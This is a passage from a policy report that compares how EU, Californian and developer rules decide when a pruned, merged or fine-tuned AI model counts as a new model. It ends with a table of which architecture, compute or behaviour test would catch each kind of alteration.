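Shortly before the guidelines appeared, outside experts working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a more direct approach. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing how the original and altered models behave. They liken the problem to the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced. An engineer could likewise change every part of a model without changing its behaviour. Under their approach, a network that has just gained blocks with zero output would not count as new.

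They describe two direct measurements. One compares the models' capability profiles, or how well each does across different skills. The other compares their answers to individual questions, which can reveal changes that averages hide. Two models that each get 80 out of 100 questions right could have failed on completely different questions, and so disagree on 40 of them. Pruning similarly changed the product categories that Rasymas and Kvedaras's model chose, but barely affected its score.

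Direct measurement means testing the altered model extensively. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose proxies that take less work, such as the method of fine-tuning, the compute and the amount of data. They say experiments are needed to establish how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour. The one-third rule is one such proxy. The refusal losses after pruning suggest that compute alone predicts changes in behaviour badly.

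They leave open how large a change makes a model new, which they regard as a policy question. A single threshold would be hard to choose. A change in one answer out of a hundred might not matter for trivia questions but be serious for requests about nerve agents, so any useful rule would have to weight some behaviours more heavily than others. It would also have to count refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately, or a drop in one could cancel out a rise in the other.

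Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model. They doubt that one will appear soon, because the result depends on data that nobody has seen yet. Some alterations involve no unseen data. If an engineer deletes layers 12 and 13, or merges two named models in equal shares, the original developer can build exactly that model and test it, although the number of possible alterations limits how many the developer can cover this way.

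### Alterations planned in advance

The AI Act already requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change becomes the system's provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the definition does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

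Rules that treat an altered model as a new one affect someone who prunes the model inside a recruitment tool. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists distillation and changes of architecture among the alterations that could affect compliance. A company that expects to need a smaller version could have assessors examine the full and pruned models together, then switch later without a new assessment. It would have to use only the versions they examined, because removing even one more layer can sharply reduce performance.

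EU product guidance, which CERRE suggests as a model, also exempts manufacturers from repeating tests on aspects of a product that a substantial modification did not affect. This works well for a machine that gets a new motor but keeps the same safety cage. Unaffected aspects are much harder to identify in a neural network, because changing one layer alters the input to every later layer. Pruning clearly leaves the training data unchanged, but it may affect which requests the model refuses, even when an engineer removes only layers that seem unrelated to refusals.

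CERRE also describes a hospital where one system rates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its threshold for raising an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Replacing a model with a pruned version could have the same effect on any software that depends on the model's output, so testing the altered model alone may not be enough.

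According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), EU lawmakers postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

### California and the developers' own policies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses similar wording. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it counts operations from later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards that total. It does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description, so two companies could make the same alteration and only one would have to report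 it.

The law applies to people who train such models with that much computing power. A hobbyist who repeated the layers of a frontier model with public weights, or merged two such models, would probably not have to report anything.

Developers had set their own triggers before these laws. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also includes gains from better training methods, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Companies revise these policies often, so the figures are useful mainly as examples of possible triggers.

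Both triggers depend on a model becoming more capable. They suit a developer that is steadily improving its own model, but a pruned model that has lost skills and refusals together would not set them off. OpenAI's April 2025 framework came closer to covering that case. It called for another review when a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model meant that the earlier report on its capabilities or its safeguards no longer reasonably applied. The examples were changes such as releasing the weights, but the same test suits any alteration because it depends on whether the old evidence still applies rather than how much the model has improved.

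### What each kind of test would catch

A regulator could also treat a model as new whenever the number or arrangement of its parts changes. None of the rules above relies mainly on such an architecture test, though the code of practice includes architectural details in its comparison. The table compares the architecture test with a compute test, which uses the EU's one-third threshold, and a behaviour test, which compares the altered model's answers with its parent's. In the table, someone other than the original developer makes the change.

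| Alteration | Architecture test | Compute test | Behaviour test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding blocks that output zero, before any training | Catches it | Misses it | Finds no change, correctly |
| Training only the added blocks, as in LLaMA Pro | Catches it | Misses it, at 5 per cent or less | Catches it |
| Repeating layers with no training | Catches it if the record includes the order in which layers run | Misses it | Catches it if the questions cover the skills that changed |
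| Depth up-scaling with further pretraining | Catches it | Catches it after about 1.7 trillion tokens in the worked example | Catches it |
| Deleting layers, then a short healing run | Catches it | Misses it | Catches lost refusals if it scores harmful and harmless prompts separately |
| Removing experts | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the questions go beyond the subjects and languages used to choose the experts |
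| Setting individual weights to zero | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, but safety must have its own questions |
| Pruning, then long distillation | Catches it | Misses it unless the retraining is very long | Catches it |
| Merging fine-tuned versions of one model | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the questions include skills that none of the ingredients had |
| Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful answers | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the questions include harmful requests |
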